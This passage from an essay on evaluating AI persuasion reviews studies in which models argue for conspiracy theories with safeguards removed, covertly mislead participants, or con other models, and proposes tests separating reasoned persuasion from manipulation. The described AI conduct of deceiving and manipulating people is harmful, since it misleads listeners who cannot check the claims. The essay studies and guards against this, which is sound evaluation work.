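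Arguing for the truth had an advantage that the averages don't show. The model without its safeguards moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, while arguing for one had little effect. So people may have been more willing to entertain a false theory than to repeat it.

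Listeners' opinions of the persuader can't replace this test. Listeners rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and found the model more collaborative when it was misleading them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. For the first four, the model was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to trust the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants who had just had four conversations full of mistaken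 reasoning were no harder to persuade than those who had heard correct reasoning. The model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

The truth helped only when participants were already very confident of their answer, perhaps because they knew enough about those questions to check the reasoning. The same persuader could therefore pass this test with experts and fail it with everyone else, so the tester should recruit people like those who will use the persuader.

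Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a bare hint, such as a statement that the correct answer is A. True hints had no advantage over false ones, since a hint contains no reasoning to assess. If true claims have no more of an advantage in a full conversation than they do as bare hints, the arguments aren't helping the listener tell true from false.

True and false claims can also differ in how well they persuade because the persuader tries harder with one than the other. When Costello and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, it almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so a gap there would reflect what the model is willing to do rather than how its arguments work. The test also needs claims whose truth someone has established, so it can't directly cover questions of value, such as whether the town should value its library over its flood defences.

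### After the best rebuttal

A listener who has heard only the persuader may not know what is wrong with its argument. The tester can supply the strongest available reply and then measure belief again. Here is an invented example, with belief shifts in points out of 100:

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| After the persuader's argument | 12 | 10 |
| After the best rebuttal | 9 | 2 |
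| Share remaining | 75% | 20% |

The first row covers people who never hear the other side. They move almost as far towards false claims as towards true ones, so this persuader is dangerous to anyone who hears only its side. The second row shows how much of each shift people keep once they know the main objection. They keep most of the shift towards the truth and little of the shift towards falsehood, so the arguments for the true claims contained something the objection didn't refute.

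A tester needs both rows. People can tell this persuader's good arguments from its bad ones with help, but a tester who saw only 12 and 10 might conclude that they can't. Few listeners will ever get the rebuttal, so a tester who saw only 9 and 2 might think the persuader is safer to release than it is.

Measuring both true and false claims also keeps a tester from overrating the listeners' judgement. If the shift after the rebuttal were 1 for both kinds of claim, the listeners would simply have followed whoever spoke last. A tester who used only false claims would see the shift fall from 10 to 1 and conclude that the listeners had judged well.

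The tester also needs a group that hears only the rebuttal. Suppose the rebuttal alone lowers belief in the true claims by 3 points and in the false ones by 8. People who heard both sides would then end up 12 points higher on the true claims (9 + 3) and 10 points higher on the false ones (2 + 8) than people who heard only the rebuttal. Those differences equal the original shifts, so the persuader's false argument would have kept its full effect, and the rebuttal would only have offset it by lowering belief separately. The fall from 10 to 2 shows that the false argument lost most of its effect only if the rebuttal does little to people who never heard that argument.

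The rebuttals must also be equally good. A weak rebuttal to the true claims would leave 9 points intact regardless of what the persuader had said, and a rebuttal with an invented statistic might defeat a sound argument. The tester should fact-check the rebuttals as strictly as the persuader's claims.

These comparisons need many participants. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, belief shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point gap between 9 and 2 requires about 155 people in each group, and the same chance of detecting the two-point gap between 12 and 10 requires about 1,900. A smaller study that finds no truth advantage may have missed a small one.

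Costello and colleagues ran half of this test. After the model with its safeguards removed had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. This is encouraging because it suggests a correction can fully reverse the damage if it reaches the person.

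But the correction also told participants that the model had misled them, which may have led them to reject everything it had said. The experiment can't separate that reaction from the effect of the rebuttal. Participants whom the model had argued *out* of a theory also didn't hear the best case for it, so the experiment didn't measure how well the true side would have held up.

### Disclosing the persuader's aim

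If a model's influence depends on listeners mistaking it for an impartial adviser, that influence should shrink when they learn it is an advocate. A tester can tell half the listeners beforehand, "This model has instructions to argue for the barrier, whatever the evidence," and compare the model's influence on the two groups.

The DeepMind experiments don't answer this question, because the model had a covert goal in both versions. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden incentives only after the final ratings, and Costello and colleagues revealed the deception together with the correction. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is a different disclosure, since they may know that and still not know that a supplement company is paying for the chatbot's advice.

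People may shift less once they know the persuader's aim, even if the persuader wasn't manipulating them, because sensible listeners expect an advocate to leave out whatever hurts her case and so give her evidence less weight. The tester learns from the shift that remains. If people move 12 points when the aim is hidden and 9 when they know it, most of the effect didn't depend on hiding the aim. If they move only 1 point when they know it, nearly all of the effect depended on hiding it.

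Disclosing a persuader's aim won't expose one that openly takes a side and then lies about the facts. The listener knows which side it is arguing for, but not that the engineer's survey is invented.

### Questions for the listener

In the remaining tests, the tester asks the listener about more than his conclusion. Before the conversation, the tester can give him a list of statements and ask which he accepts. The list for the barrier might include "The town should pay for prevention that saves money" and "The town has a special duty to its poorest residents", along with some irrelevant statements so he can't guess what the persuader will argue. Afterwards, the tester counts how many of the persuader's premises the listener had accepted beforehand or granted after seeing evidence.

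This test catches a persuader that writes "as we both agree" before a claim the listener rejects. It also shows whether the persuader found the listener's actual premises or gave everyone the same speech. It doesn't show whether those premises are true, so a persuader that exploits the listener's mistaken belief that floods come every five years will get full marks here, but should fail the fact check.

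The experiments by Akbulut, Costello, Shen and Jones all measured how much people were persuaded, and several asked what people thought of the model. None of those measures shows whether listeners believed the premises that persuaded them. Researchers could test this by asking people the kind of questions that Han and colleagues asked ToMAP's simulated listener.

The tester can also ask the listener to write down the persuader's main argument and the best objection to it. A listener who can say that the flood barrier pays for itself in six years, unless the drains cause half the flooding, has understood the case. If a listener's opinion has shifted 20 points but they remember only that there were a lot of figures, they may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of their quality.

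One test asks listeners to restate the argument and name an objection to it. Restating the argument shows that they understood it, not that it moved them. Someone can recite a fallacy fluently, or forget the details of a sound argument and still be right to trust the conclusion they drew at the time. The tester should therefore ask straight after the conversation, and graders should mark the answers without knowing how much each listener's view changed. The objection is more informative because many listeners won't be able to name a problem the persuader never mentioned, so the question can reveal omissions that a claim-by-claim fact check would miss.

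### Measuring again later

A listener may agree at the end of a conversation out of politeness or fatigue. Asking again some weeks later removes much of that effect. The listener can also hear other people's objections in the meantime, so the delay works as an uncontrolled version of the rebuttal test.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months in their study of expert persuaders and found that most of the persuasive effect had faded. Shen and colleagues list the lack of a follow-up as a limitation of their own experiment, though they cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which arguments against conspiracy theories had durable effects.

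One test is whether shifts towards the truth last longer than shifts towards falsehood. This is ethically awkward to measure, because experimenters who have persuaded someone of a conspiracy theory have to correct it the same day, as Costello and colleagues did, which leaves no uncorrected false belief to measure a month later. A delay of a week or two would be easier to justify with harmless questions, like the physics puzzles that Jones and colleagues used. This is the weakest of the tests when used alone, because a lasting belief may still be false and a reasoned one may fade from lack of use.

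### What a model's score means

Developers often want a single figure that shows whether one model is a more dangerous persuader than another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) tested whether such figures agree by running nine published automated methods on the same 15 models. One method gave unstable results, so the main analysis uses the other eight. Some of these test honest advocacy, such as raising another model's support for a social policy, while others test deception.

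They compared the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation across pairs of methods was 0.25, and measurement noise explains little of the disagreement. The methods agreed mainly on the weaker models, which most of them placed near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00.

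Refusals caused part of the disagreement. A model that declines a task scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. When the researchers left out refused attempts, the average correlation rose to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 is the clearest example. It ranked in the top two on four of the five methods that ask for rational persuasion, and in the bottom two on all three that ask for manipulation. It refused every round of one manipulation task and nearly every round of another.

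Models can also decline without saying so. One method asks for a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, against 63% for the typical model. Suppose that corrections never convince anyone of the false claim:

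- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 33% of attempts succeed
- A model that declines 12% of the time and is otherwise typical: 0.88 × 0.63 ≈ 55%

The second model looks more dangerous, although it persuades less well whenever both models try. The score multiplies ability by willingness, so a reader can't recover either from the score alone. This matters for anyone training a persuader, because training or a change of prompt could remove the unwillingness and leave the ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, including indirect ones.

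Rankings of how much models manipulate also change with the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, such as selling a defective product, bargaining over tokens and sorting someone's email. The average rank correlation across the first five settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any one of these correlations could be far from the true value, but nothing in them suggests that a model has a general level of manipulativeness that one test could measure.

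When a model could misrepresent its intentions, as in bargaining, manipulation depended mostly on whether the prompt allowed dishonesty and what the model stood to gain. Manipulation through misrepresented facts depended mostly on how much honesty would hurt the model. A seller with a good product had little reason to lie, regardless of the prompt. A tester who gives a persuader only strong cases will therefore see it at its most honest. The tester should present the flood barrier once with figures that support it and once with figures that don't.

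### What developers test

Developers now use persuasion tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makers of the most capable models commit to assessing risks including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind published earlier results from its experiments in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and safety report, and the March 2026 paper explains the methods.

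OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 included two games between models. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of another model. In MakeMeSay, it tries to make another model say a secret word without noticing. Both games measure how well a model tricks another model, so they would reveal little about a persuader that argues from evidence. Such a persuader could fail at both games and still change many people's minds.

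In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also have models persuade other models, and conclude that recent reasoning models are much better at it than earlier ones. Training models to resist persuasion cut the measured opinion shift by up to 62%. Without a comparison between true and false claims, the smaller shift may just mean that the models became harder to persuade of anything, true or false.

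These tests are well suited to warning of a model that could deceive people on a large scale, and a low score is a reason to worry less about fraud. But a low score isn't evidence that the model persuades by reasoning, because a model can score low by refusing, by being inept, or by using methods the test doesn't cover.

### A combined test

One experiment could include all of these checks. Each listener in the four main groups would hear the persuader argue for either a true or a false claim, and half the listeners for each type of claim would know the persuader's aim. The true and false claims would be matched for how plausible people find them, and the false ones would be harmless enough to leave uncorrected for two weeks. Two more groups would hear only the rebuttal. With 155 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would need 930 people.

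Everyone would first rate the claim and the list of possible premises. After the conversation, they would rate the claim again and write out the argument and the main objection. Half of those who had talked to the persuader would then read the rebuttal and give another rating, and the other half would give theirs two weeks later. Each of these two ratings would come from about 155 people for each kind of claim, if the tester pooled those who knew the aim with those who didn't. Auditors would check the transcripts for techniques, false claims, omissions and refusals.

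| Part of the test | Failed result | What the failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Manipulative cues are common | The persuader attempts manipulation, whether or not it works |
| Facts | The claims that persuaded people are false or misleading | It deceives people, even if every inference is valid |
| True and false claims | The shifts are about equal | Its listeners can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones |
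| Best rebuttal | The shift towards false claims survives | Its false arguments mislead even people who have heard the answer |
| Best rebuttal | The shift towards true claims disappears | Its case was weak, or listeners follow the last speaker |
| Disclosure | Most of the shift disappears | It relied on passing for an impartial adviser |
| Premises | Listeners never accepted the premises it used | Something other than the stated argument moved them |
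| Restatement | People who moved can't give the argument or an objection | They may have responded to volume or confidence |
| Delay | The shift fades | Agreement was shallow, or people simply forgot |

Some failures matter more than others. If the persuader deceived people about the facts, those who believed the false claim were not persuaded by reason, whatever the other results are. A shift in opinion that fades within two weeks is only weak evidence against reasoned persuasion. If true and false claims shift opinion equally, but only the shifts from true claims survive rebuttal, the persuader may be fit for a debate with a competent opponent but unfit for a private chat.

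A persuader can also pass merely because it refused to argue for most of the false claims. The shift towards those claims will then be small, even if its arguments are excellent when it makes them. The tester should report how often the model refused, and give the comparison both for all conversations and for only those in which it argued for the claim. Both results are needed because the second set isn't a random sample: the model may refuse the most blatant falsehoods and argue for the subtler ones.
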